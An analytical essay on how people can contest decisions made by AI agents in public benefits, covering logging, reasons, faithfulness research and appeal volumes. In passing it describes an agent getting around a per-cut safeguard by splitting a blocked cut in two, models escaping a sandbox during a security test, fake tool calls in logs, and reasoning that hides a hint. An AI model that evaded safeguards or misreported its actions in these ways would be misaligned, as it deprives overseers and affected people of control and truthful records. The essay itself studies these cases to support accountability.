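In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines several reasons for requiring a human decision-maker, including accuracy, participation and individual treatment, and finds that none supports a general right to one. Human decisions can also be biased, inconsistent and hard to explain. People can take part in an automated process by supplying information, and an official who follows a rigid rule gives them little individual attention. Huq suggests that a right to "a well-calibrated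 machine decision", meaning one from a system that meets proper standards of accuracy, fairness and privacy, may serve people better.

His doubts are stronger now than in 2020, because AI systems have become much better at reading documents and weighing evidence. An AI reviewer that obtained the employer's pay records would very likely restore the recipient's 500 dollars, and faster than a tribunal, while a tired official who trusts what the computer shows might not restore the money.

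Huq's argument is compatible with a right to contest, though, and Kaminski and Urban's case does not depend on every reviewer being human. The recipient needs a reviewer, human or AI, that will look at new evidence, does not share the first agent's mistake and has the power to change the payment. A well-designed AI system could meet those conditions for a payslip. An AI reviewer is harder to accept when it has to choose among lawful outcomes, such as whether to waive a debt for a woman who stopped work to nurse a dying parent, because people reasonably expect an identifiable official to answer for that choice.

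A sensible law would therefore focus more on what the reviewer must do than on whether the reviewer is human. Article 22's requirement for human intervention is easy to satisfy badly, since an insurer can assign one employee to confirm hundreds of decisions a day. The ICO's draft conditions on authority, data and new evidence would help the woman with the bank statements more.

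## What an agent must record for each kind of review

Under the ICO's draft guidance, a reviewer should see all the relevant data that an automated system used, which is possible only if someone saved it. When a clerk misreads a payslip, the file usually contains the payslip, some notes and the clerk's name, so a reviewer can call the clerk. An agent leaves only the records its operator chose to store. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that an agent's decisions and tool calls disappear when its session ends, so a reviewer has no one to ask about them.

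The records an operator should keep depend on the kind of review. A merits reviewer needs facts about the recipient, while a judge on process review needs to know what the agent and the agency did.

### Evidence about the person

In the benefits case, a tribunal member has to decide what the recipient earned, which formula applied and what payment follows. The employer's pay records may be enough for that, but a good record from the agent lets the member and the recipient see at once which fact is in dispute.

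The record should hold both the document and the agent's reading of it. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes an appeal as a dialogue in which a person can challenge the system's input, algorithm or output. Even a claim taken directly from a document, such as a person's age from an ID card, is open to dispute, because the document may be wrong or the system may have misread it. If an agency stores only the figure 1,800, it cannot tell whether an error came from the employer or from its own agent.

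Logs often lack this detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database. The log records that the query happened, but not what the agent asked for or what came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. An entry reading "opened payslip, 09:14" would have the same fault.

The agent must also record which version of the rule applied in the disputed fortnight. If the agency later raised the earnings threshold from 300 to 320 dollars, a reviewer who applied the new threshold to that fortnight would set the payment at 510 dollars instead of 500.

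Finally, she must be able to add facts. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) argues that a right to contest must let people present relevant factors that the automated process left out. The agent should record her bank statements with the date she sent them, without overwriting earlier entries, because a judge may later have to decide whether the agency acted lawfully on the information it had at the time.

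### Evidence about the run

A judge would want to know who allowed the agent to change payments, under which legal power and within what limits. A log entry showing that the agent cut a payment does not answer these questions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a log can support a legal finding only if it records the relationship on which the finding depends. To show that the agent had authority, the log must show that somebody had granted it, that it covered this action and that nobody had withdrawn it before the agent acted. Janssen plans to test the argument on panels of experts but has not reported results. The argument hardly depends on those results, because experts cannot tell from a log when authority was withdrawn if the log does not record the date.

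The record should include the agent's instructions and the exact version of its model. Kainan and Hershman's format has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, because one product name can cover several dated versions.

The record should also list the tool calls in order, including those that failed. Suppose a safeguard blocks any single cut above 400 dollars. The agent tries to take 450 off the recipient's payment, fails, and then makes two cuts of 225. Each cut looks permissible alone, and only the blocked attempt shows that the agent got around the safeguard. Nian and colleagues found that existing tools often leave out retries, approvals and handovers between agents.

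An agent's omissions are harder to record than its actions. If the log contains no request to the employer, the agent may never have made one, or the software may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run. An agency could also list the sources available to the agent at the start of the run. If the employer's pay records were on that list and the agent never opened them, the recipient would have a better argument that the agency failed to make reasonable inquiries.

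The record of a human approval needs more than a name and a time. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a logged confirmation from permission tied to the details of an action. If the log shows only that an official clicked "approve" at 10:04, the official might have been approving anything. A tied permission would cover only a specific action, such as a cut from 500 to 50 for this recipient. The agency should also keep a record of what the official saw on the screen, because a court may have to decide whether the oversight was meaningful.

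### Both records in the benefits case

The table shows what the agency should have stored. The payslip's document number, 17, is invented.

| Record | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Merits | Documents on the file | Payslip for the latest fortnight, 900 dollars, document 17 |
| Merits | **Source of each amount counted (exposes the double count)** | **900 from document 17; 900 from document 17** |
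| Merits | Finding | Income of 1,800 |
| Merits | Rule in force | 800, less 50 cents for each dollar above 300 |
| Merits | Result | 50 a fortnight, and a debt of 2,700 |
| Merits | New facts | Bank statements, with the date she sent them |
| Process | Authority | The legal power, the responsible official and the agent's limits |
| Process | Versions | Model, instructions and agency policy on the day |
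| Process | Actions in order | Opened the file, read document 17 twice, cut the rate, raised the debt, sent the notice, passed on the debt |
| Process | Available but not consulted | Employer's pay records |
| Process | Notice | After the cut; none before it |
| Process | Human approval | None |
| Process | Protection against alteration | A code that reveals later changes |

Only the source field proves the mistake. The finding of 1,800 looks plausible on its own, and the list of actions at most raises suspicion, because an agent may harmlessly read a document twice. The source field would also show that the debt is based on this one payslip.

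The document number would not reveal the duplicate if somebody had uploaded the payslip twice under two numbers. A file fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, would reveal identical copies but not a second scan of the same page. The agency should therefore also store the employer and pay period for each amount. These records don't help if the employer's payslip is wrong, in which case the recipient has to rely on her new facts.

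### Whether a reviewer can trust the log

A log may be incomplete or false, and somebody may have changed it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection against changes. With no protection, people with access can edit entries unnoticed. An append-only log stops them deleting or reordering entries. In a chained log, each entry carries a fingerprint linking it to the one before, so an edit breaks the chain. A signed log lets outsiders check the entries without relying on the agency's system. Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection against undetected editing.

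Delay is a poor reason for not keeping these records. Nian and colleagues cite a tool that checks and signs an agent's actions before they happen, adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. A model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

But a signature proves only that a particular system produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that the record may still omit facts or contain false statements. If the agent wrongly writes "two payslips found" and the system signs the entry, the signature is still valid.

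*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends testing an agent's log against a record that the agent does not write, which here could be the payment system's ledger. If the ledger shows two changes to the recipient's rate and the log shows one, the log is incomplete. There is already evidence that agents' records can be unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI models that should have stayed offline during a security test reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review that found fake tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. For the same reason, they would keep the logs out of the agent's reach.

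The agency has an interest in the result too, so it should not be the only body able to verify the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests anchoring logs to an outside register. The agency could store only the log's cryptographic fingerprint there, which would reveal any later change to the log without exposing the recipient's data.

The benefits agent also passed the debt to a recovery agent, and *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log captures the whole decision when several agents are involved. The recovery agent's log would begin with a debt of 2,700 dollars and could show no errors after that point. Both logs need the same case number, and each agent needs its own identifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping such records coherent to whoever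 operates the software that coordinates the agents. Kainan and Hershman's format makes the agent's identifier optional but requires the accountable owner. That priority is sensible for review because a court can give orders to an agency or an official but not to an agent.

Agencies do not yet have an established standard to adopt. Kainan and Hershman know of none in wide use, and they have proposed a design but have not reported it in operation. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites version 11 of a draft format for agent audit trails at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A benefits agency would do well to follow the rule in that paper's title, so that an agent cannot cut a payment unless the system can save the record.

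### Why running the agent again proves little

An agency might offer to rerun the agent on the recipient's file. Landau and colleagues would expect the agency to be able to do this, since they hold that a contestable system must produce the same output from the same input when somebody challenges it. That requirement is fair for the formula, which should turn an income of 1,800 into a payment of 50 every time. It is much harder to meet for the model that read the payslip, and getting the same reading again would not show that the reading was right.

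A rerun gives a merits reviewer no new evidence about the recipient, whatever its result. A judge wants to know what happened on the day of the cut, which a later run does not show.

Agents vary between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same results. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order in which agents used the tools scored 0.87, and the details they entered into them scored 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final texts matched exactly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. Yagubyan also found that differences in the details did not predict failure, because many were trivial, such as the wording of a search. For a payments agent, however, the details include the amount of money, where a difference would matter.

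The test used a common default setting for temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words. Setting it to zero reduces the variation but does not remove it. *MemCode* (2026) describes six runs of the same test at zero, with between 1,199 and 1,212 correct answers out of 1,540. Individual answers may have varied more than these totals, since an answer that became right could offset one that became wrong. Hardware contributes to the variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the type of chip and the number of requests it processed together changed the probabilities that models assign to words.

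The supplier may also have changed the model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns researchers that commercial providers change models without notice, altering outputs over time, and advises them to archive the original outputs. Agencies should archive theirs too, because if the supplier has withdrawn the old model, a rerun tests only its successor.

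A more careful method is to redo one step and see whether the final result changes. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows that this test misses the influence of any step that always gives the same output, because redoing the step changes nothing. If an agent always counts the payslip twice, for example, the test would not reveal that the double counting affected the result. Mahale demonstrated this on a small invented model, not a working system, but the logic applies to any step that never varies.

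Reruns are more useful for testing the agent in general. Suppose it counts a payslip twice on one run in 50. Ten reruns of the recipient's file would all come out right about 82% of the time (0.98^10), so ten correct results would be weak evidence about her case. Running the agent on several hundred files with known incomes would give a fair estimate of its error rate. A judge could use that estimate to decide whether the agency was reasonable to rely on the agent, and whether to send a case back to it.

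### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed general logging duties, but they have not taken effect yet. The EU published the changes that postponed them in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name, from deployers, who use it. The dates below are for high-risk uses such as benefits decisions. For AI in regulated products, the logging duties start on 2 August 2028.

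| Article | Who | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision on request | 2 August 2026 |

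For about sixteen months, then, people have a right to an explanation, but nobody has a duty under the Act to keep the logs an explanation would rely on. The gap may be longer for public benefits. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to make existing systems comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. Read literally, the exemption for existing systems could also delay the right to an explanation.

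Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system. Helping people challenge decisions is not among its purposes, so the logs may not show that a payslip was counted twice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the law specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A similar rule on inputs would have helped the benefits recipient.

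Technical standards may specify what logs must contain. Mahale notes that the Commission's request for a logging standard requires only that it cover everything in Article 12, which leaves the contents as open as before. A draft European standard on logging finished public consultation in August 2026, but its text is not public.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a benefits agency might have to keep its logs longer. But the median case at Australia's tribunal recently took 63 weeks. At that pace, a European agency that kept logs only for the minimum would delete them well before a hearing. Providers must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years. A better rule would require agencies to keep the record until the time for seeking review has passed and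 any review has ended.

From December 2027, regulators will be able to demand the logs from a provider. The person affected gets an explanation, but would have to seek the underlying record through data protection law or the rules of the court or tribunal.

### The limits on disclosure

A record detailed enough for reviewers to answer every question would hold a lot of private information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a complete log as a high-value target for attackers, since it may include the whole task, retrieved personal data and details of access permissions. Some of that data may be about people other than the recipient, such as a partner or colleagues on the same payroll.

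*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes giving each reader a different view. Auditors would see policy versions and overrides, while the person affected would see only the action involving her, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but she would learn nothing new from a "claimed basis" of "income of 1,800". Her view should include the source of each amount, which is her own data anyway.

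Suppliers may object that logs reveal trade secrets. Landau and colleagues would have government contracts bar suppliers from using such claims to frustrate a challenge. The objection is weak in merits review, because a payslip, a published formula and a sum contain no trade secrets. It is stronger for the process record, which might reveal a supplier's instructions to its model or an agency's checks for fraud. A court could let the recipient's lawyer or an expert see those parts in confidence, but the agency may be unable to produce them at all if its contract doesn't give it access.

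Storage is a smaller obstacle, except for the links showing which information led to which result. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, these are the most expensive entries to record and search at scale. The field that exposes the double count is one of these links. An agency can limit the cost by storing links only for the facts that determine a payment. It does not need them for every sentence the agent wrote, including its reasoning, which may be unreliable anyway.

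Even a complete record may be useless to the recipient if engineers wrote it for each other. Kainan and Hershman's format records a session as a series of coded events, with file fingerprints and version numbers. A benefits recipient could have all of it and still not find the payslip that was counted twice. Landau and colleagues say that a notice should let people understand how the agency reached its decision and what they must present to contest it. The agency could fill in a fixed sentence from the stored fields, such as "We counted 900 dollars from document 17 and 900 dollars from document 17." A summary of the log by another AI system would read more smoothly, but it might refer to "two payslips" and hide the error.

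## What reasons each review needs, and whether an AI agent can give them

If the notice reads "We counted 900 dollars from document 17 and 900 dollars from document 17", the recipient knows which fact to dispute, but not why the agent counted the payslip twice. People use "reasons" for both kinds of information and for two others, and much of the disagreement about whether an AI system can give reasons comes from confusing the four.

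### Four things people call reasons

| | What it is | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The facts and the rule that support the result | Her income was 1,800, and the formula turns that into 50 |
| Cause | Whatever made the model produce its output | Perhaps the payslip appeared twice in the text the model was processing |
| Working text | What the model writes while it does the task | "Two payslips of 900, total 1,800" |
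| Later explanation | An account that a person or a program writes afterwards | "Your payment fell because your income rose" |

Lawyers usually use "reasons" to mean the justification for a decision. A justification can be sound even if it played no part in producing the answer. Someone who guesses that 17 times 23 is 391 and then multiplies it out has a good justification for 391, although the multiplication did not cause the guess. Conversely, the agent's working text may describe exactly how it arrived at 1,800 even though 1,800 is wrong.

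### Merits reviewers can write their own

A merits reviewer needs only a justification. In the benefits case, the tribunal member can write one from the pay records and the formula, without the agent's help.

Austrian courts work in much the same way. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026), together with scholars of nine other legal systems, considered an invented dispute in which a Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the local authority refuses the licence, explaining only that granting it would be contrary to the public interest. In Austria the refusal would be unlawful for lack of adequate reasons, but instead of sending the case back to the authority, the administrative court would have to decide the application itself and give its own reasons.

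This has a drawback. In the version of the benefits case where the recipient really has two jobs, the tribunal would properly explain the cut only months after the money stopped.

### Courts and the real basis of a decision

American courts are much less willing to accept reasons given after a decision. In *SEC v Chenery Corporation* (1943), managers of a utility holding company had bought shares during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other investors. The Commission thought earlier court rulings on managers' duties required this, but the Supreme Court read those rulings differently. The Commission's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the order anyway. The Court would not uphold it on that basis, because the Commission had not relied on its experience when it made the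 order. The Court held that an agency's decision must be judged on the grounds the agency gave at the time.

The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. So the rule may change nothing for the person who wins the first case. It is meant to keep the decision with the body Congress chose to make it, since judges who upheld an order for their own reasons would in effect be making the decision themselves.

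Suppose the benefits agency discovers, just before the hearing, that the recipient had a second job that paid 900 dollars in the disputed fortnight. Her income was 1,800 after all, and the cut to 50 was correct by accident. Under the *Chenery* rule, a judge could not uphold the cut on that ground, because the agency had based it on counting one payslip twice. The agency would have to make a new decision based on the second job. A merits reviewer could hear from her about the second job and affirm the cut at once.

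Canadian judges reach a similar result. Under *Vavilov*, a judge reads the official's reasons together with the record but may not supply better ones to uphold the decision. A decision that somebody could have justified therefore still fails if the official's own reasons don't support it.

Elsewhere, the rules on reasons given after a decision vary. The scholar who answered for the UK alongside Zußner and Wang says English courts may accept later evidence that clarifies a decision, but generally not evidence that changes its basis. A Dutch court can annul a badly explained refusal but leave its effects in place once the authority has explained it properly. German law lets an authority supply missing reasons during a dispute, but only those it actually had when it made the decision. German law doesn't currently allow self-learning software to exercise discretion alone. If it did, the German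 contributors conclude, the authority would have to find out why the software decided as it did and present that to the court.

That is far harder than meeting the American rule. An agency can satisfy *Chenery* by giving its grounds at the time and sticking to them, whereas the German standard would require it to know what caused the decision. Both standards assume that an agency's stated reasons are the ones it acted on. That assumption is less safe when an AI agent decides and a separate program, which sees only the result, writes the notice. The notice then explains the decision after the fact, even if it goes out within the same minute.

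### What the experiments show about written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agency might offer an AI agent's written reasoning as proof of the real basis for its decision. Researchers have tested whether such text includes the factors that actually led to the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint might be, for example, that a Stanford professor favoured that answer or that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 of 41,832 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint. An AI judge found that the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

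The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for the hint about the model's own earlier answer. This is a concern for a benefits agency, whose agent may well find its own old notes on a file. If a note from last month reads "two jobs", the agent could follow it and write reasoning that mentions only the payslip.

The gap was wider in the answers a user would see. A rougher count based on keywords found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suspects that the models systematically suppress the information. But the task only required them to pick an option, so a short answer that omits the hint is not necessarily concealment. Still, a recipient normally gets only the final text, so a notice drawn from an agent's final answer could easily leave out the part she needs.

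These percentages depend heavily on the test. A 2025 Anthropic study found acknowledgement rates of 25% for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second way of scoring Young's data raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. So none of these figures predicts how often a particular benefits agent would leave something out.

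*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) separates incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that mattered, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A court would care about both incomplete and unsound explanations, because an omitted factor may be one that the law forbids the agency to consider, and a cited factor that played no part may be one that the law required it to weigh.

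But there is also evidence that a model's explanation can help an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. For example, after a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why, five other models predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 18 models and 7,000 such pairs of cases, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

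But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

This matters to people contesting loan decisions. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 8,373 pairs of applications made from real American mortgage applications. The two versions in each pair had the same income, debt and loan, but one came from a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other from a mostly white neighbourhood nearby. Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. In the worst case, a model refused 54.7% of applications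 from Hispanic areas of New York state and 34.0% of the same applications when they came from white areas.

Each refusal came with reasons, which the model chose from nine standard codes such as credit history or insufficient cash. None of the codes mentions the neighbourhood, so even a model that reported its reasons accurately could not directly name the factor that had changed the decision. An applicant who read "insufficient cash" would not have known what to challenge. When a model refused both versions of an application, the minority version usually received more reasons, even from the model whose approval rates were almost equal. Instructions to be unbiased did not reliably help. The models were small and a few years old, and larger ones may do better.

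Agarwal and colleagues found the neighbourhood's influence by changing one input and watching the output, which is probably the best way to look for causes at present. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this method. In one case, a Google model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. When the system renamed two values called "max" and "min", the mistake appeared in only one run of 30, so the names had misled the model. The paper also tests three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped an AI investigator predict the results of such experiments.

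Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The reasoning an agent does write down is therefore useful, and sometimes very good, evidence of what it did, but a judge should not treat it as a record of what caused the decision.

### Human officials rationalise too

People may be no better than AI agents at identifying the reasons for their decisions. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to prefer the rightmost one. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

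Judges have long reviewed decisions while seldom asking what went on in the official's head. Written reasons are still useful because they commit the agency to a position. If an agency writes that it cut a woman's payment because her income was 1,800, she can challenge that figure, and the agency cannot later tell the court that the real reason was a partner living in her house. Reasons bind the agency in this way whatever produced them, so an AI agent's notice can bind it just as well as a clerk's letter.

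This reply is almost entirely right for a payment fixed by a formula. If she earned 1,800, the rate is 50, and nothing else about the agent matters. The reply is much weaker where the law leaves a choice. Suppose the agency refuses to waive a debt because of "insufficient hardship", but the agent would have agreed to the waiver if she had lived in a richer suburb. Reviewing only the stated reason would then hide an unlawful one. Courts do look behind stated reasons when the evidence justifies it. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found from the record that the explanation was contrived.

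Such evidence should be easier to get from an agent than from a person, because an agency that has kept the model can run its agent through the same case thirty times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an official. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at one or two dollars.

### How much explanation the law requires

The 2023 *SCHUFA* case extended Article 22 of the GDPR to some credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice noted that the bank would not generally have that information either. The court treated the score itself as the decision, which put the duty to explain on the company that could do it. The recovery agent in the benefits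 case is in the bank's position, since it has only the amount of the debt, 2,700 dollars.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. A merely plausible account written afterwards should therefore not satisfy the rule.

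National laws differ on whether people also need the source code. In the kiosk case, Austrian law would entitle Ms Tramp to a clear understanding of the factors behind the refusal, but not to the code. An Italian court would probably order the authority to give it to her. The German contributors doubt that the code would be necessary or sufficient. For an AI agent, the Austrian position makes more sense. Most of what a model does depends on billions of numbers set in training, so a benefits recipient could read every line of the surrounding code without learning that the agent counted document 17 twice.

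Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compared legal systems and found that in hardly any of them does the duty to give reasons depend on whether a program follows fixed rules or learns from data. Legal systems differ more on the ground for striking down an unexplained decision. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, considered a tax penalty for which the authority gave no reason beyond its algorithm. Courts in Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and the UK would probably annul it for lack of reasons, while German, Estonian and French courts would look at the evidence. An authority can fix a lack of reasons by explaining its decision better, but where the court looks at the evidence, the authority has to show that the taxpayer owes the money.

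### "You would have been paid if ..."

The Court of Justice also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have been paid 500 dollars if your income had been 900". It is easy to understand, and the agency can work it out without looking inside the model. Here it would reveal the mistake at once, because her income was 900.

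But the agency could pick a different sentence. "You would have been paid 50 dollars more if you had earned 100 dollars less" is true both at the mistaken income of 1,800 and at 900, so it cannot help her find the error. "You would have been paid 800 dollars if you had earned 300 or less" is also true, but it reads like advice to work fewer hours.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, trace this problem to the two purposes an explanation can serve. It can take the decision as correct and advise the person how to get a better one next time, or it can help her show that the decision was wrong. The agency has little incentive to choose an explanation that helps her contest the decision, so Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of "what if" questions to the system themselves, with a case worker's help. For plain errors in the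 data, they recommend simply asking the person whether the record is right.

They also distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. It meets the overturning standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Her single payslip easily meets the triggering standard when compared with the notice, which gives her income as 1,800. It does not prove that she earned 900, since she might have a second job. The employer's pay records and her bank statements would probably meet the overturning standard on merits review. That standard is easier to meet on process review in this case, because the source field shows document 17 twice, which proves that the finding had no proper evidence, whatever she earned.

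If an agency opened a review only when given enough evidence to overturn the decision, the person contesting it would have to prove her case before the review began.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show why counterfactuals about a predictive model seldom reach the higher standard. If a bank's model rejects one applicant and accepts another who is almost identical, one of the two decisions is probably wrong, but the mistake may be the acceptance. They argue that a wrong input is much stronger evidence. If the rejected applicant can prove the true value, and the same model gives a different result with it, the decision-maker can refuse to change the decision only by doubting its own model. The same reasoning applies to the payslip case, with the formula in place of the model.

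A true explanation can also be useless if it is incomplete. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for American public housing with assets above the limit and a home it owns, either of which disqualifies it. A model given the rules and the application mentioned only the assets. The family could bring its assets under the limit, reapply and be refused again. Arunkumar tested 20 models on cases like this. When a refusal had several reasons, the strongest models named enough of them for the applicant to change the result in 92% to 99% of cases, and small models did so in 23% to 70%. Even the strongest averaged only 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker models a lot, but Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision rule itself.

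### A bad notice and a good one

The recipient might plausibly get a notice like this:

> Our system has reviewed your circumstances. Your new rate is 50 dollars a fortnight and you have a debt of 2,700 dollars. Your rate is lower because your income went up. If your income falls, you may get more.

The notice reads smoothly, and a model asked to explain the result in friendly language could easily write it. But her income had not gone up. The notice leaves out the 1,800 figure, so she has nothing to compare with her payslip. Its last sentence gives advice for someone whose income did rise, and does not explain the debt or mention that she can ask for a review.

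A better notice would reach her before the cut:

> We plan to reduce your payment from 500 to 50 dollars a fortnight and to ask you to repay 2,700 dollars. An AI agent worked out these amounts. We will change nothing for 28 days, so that you can check them. For the latest fortnight, we counted 900 dollars from document 17 and 900 dollars from document 17 (copy enclosed), which makes an income of 1,800 dollars. Your payment is 800 dollars, less 50 cents for each dollar you earn above 300, which leaves 50. We have no payslips for the six fortnights before, so we assumed that you earned 1,800 dollars in each of those too. If so, we overpaid you by 450 dollars each time. If you earned 900 dollars in each of the seven fortnights, your payment stays at 500 and you owe nothing. If any figure is wrong, you can call us or send a payslip or bank statement. You do not need to prove your case to ask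 for a review. If we go ahead, an officer with the power to change the result will look at everything again, and after that you can apply to the tribunal.

Most officials who read the second paragraph before posting the letter would notice the mistake, and many simple programs that look for repeated document numbers would detect it. The letter gives her the disputed fact and the documents she needs for merits review, and it commits the agency to written grounds for process review in court. The notice also gives her the hearing she never had in the original case.

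None of this requires an explanation from the model that read the payslip, because the payment system can fill in the letter from the stored fields and the formula. That method doesn't work when the agent has made a judgement, such as refusing to waive the debt of a woman who stopped work to nurse a dying parent. The agency can list the factors considered, but no stored calculation shows how they led to the refusal. Before signing such a letter, the agency should rerun the case a few dozen times, changing facts that shouldn't matter, such as her suburb, and check whether the decision changes.

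## Merits review at high volume

The letter showing the recipient that her payslip was counted twice helps only if she replies and someone has time to read her reply. An agency whose AI agents make a million decisions a year needs to know how many people will appeal, how many reviewers the appeals will require, and how many mistakes nobody will report.

### A million decisions

Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 decisions in a year and 3% of them, or 30,000, are wrong. Of the people with a wrong decision, 10% appeal, and so do 1% of the other 970,000, perhaps because they misread the rules or hope for a better result. A reviewer spends four hours on each case and gets 90% of cases right. A staff-year is 1,600 hours.

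Now suppose AI systems can draft an appeal in a minute, so 60% of people with a wrong decision appeal, as do 10% of people with a correct one. The quality of the agency's decisions hasn't changed.

| | Appeals take effort | AI makes appeals cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| Appeals against right decisions | 9,700 | 97,000 |
| All appeals | 12,700 | 115,000 |
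| Staff-years of review | 32 | 288 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 2,700 | 16,200 |
| Right decisions wrongly overturned | 970 | 9,700 |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 28,270 | 23,500 |

When appealing takes effort, review barely reduces the number of wrong decisions. Even perfect reviewers would correct only 300 more of the original mistakes, because 27,000 people who received wrong decisions never appealed. Making appeals easy reaches many more of those people but costs nine times as much. It also makes reviewers' own mistakes matter far more, since most of the extra appeals come from people whose decisions were right.

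In a benefits case, wrongly upholding a denial is worse than wrongly overturning one, because it may leave somebody unable to pay her rent, while wrongly overturning a denial gives somebody money she isn't entitled to. But in a child support case, any money that one parent wrongly gains comes from the other, so either mistake harms a parent.

An agency that kept its 32 staff-years would end the first year of cheap appeals with about 102,000 unfinished cases, or eight years' work. To keep up without hiring, it would have to cut review time from four hours per case to 26 minutes.

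### What a reversal rate shows

Critics of an agency often treat the share of appeals that succeed as the share of decisions that are wrong. In the example, 29% of appeals succeed at first, nearly ten times the true error rate. When appeals are cheap, the figure falls to 23%, and the agency could claim an improvement even though the quality of its decisions has not changed.

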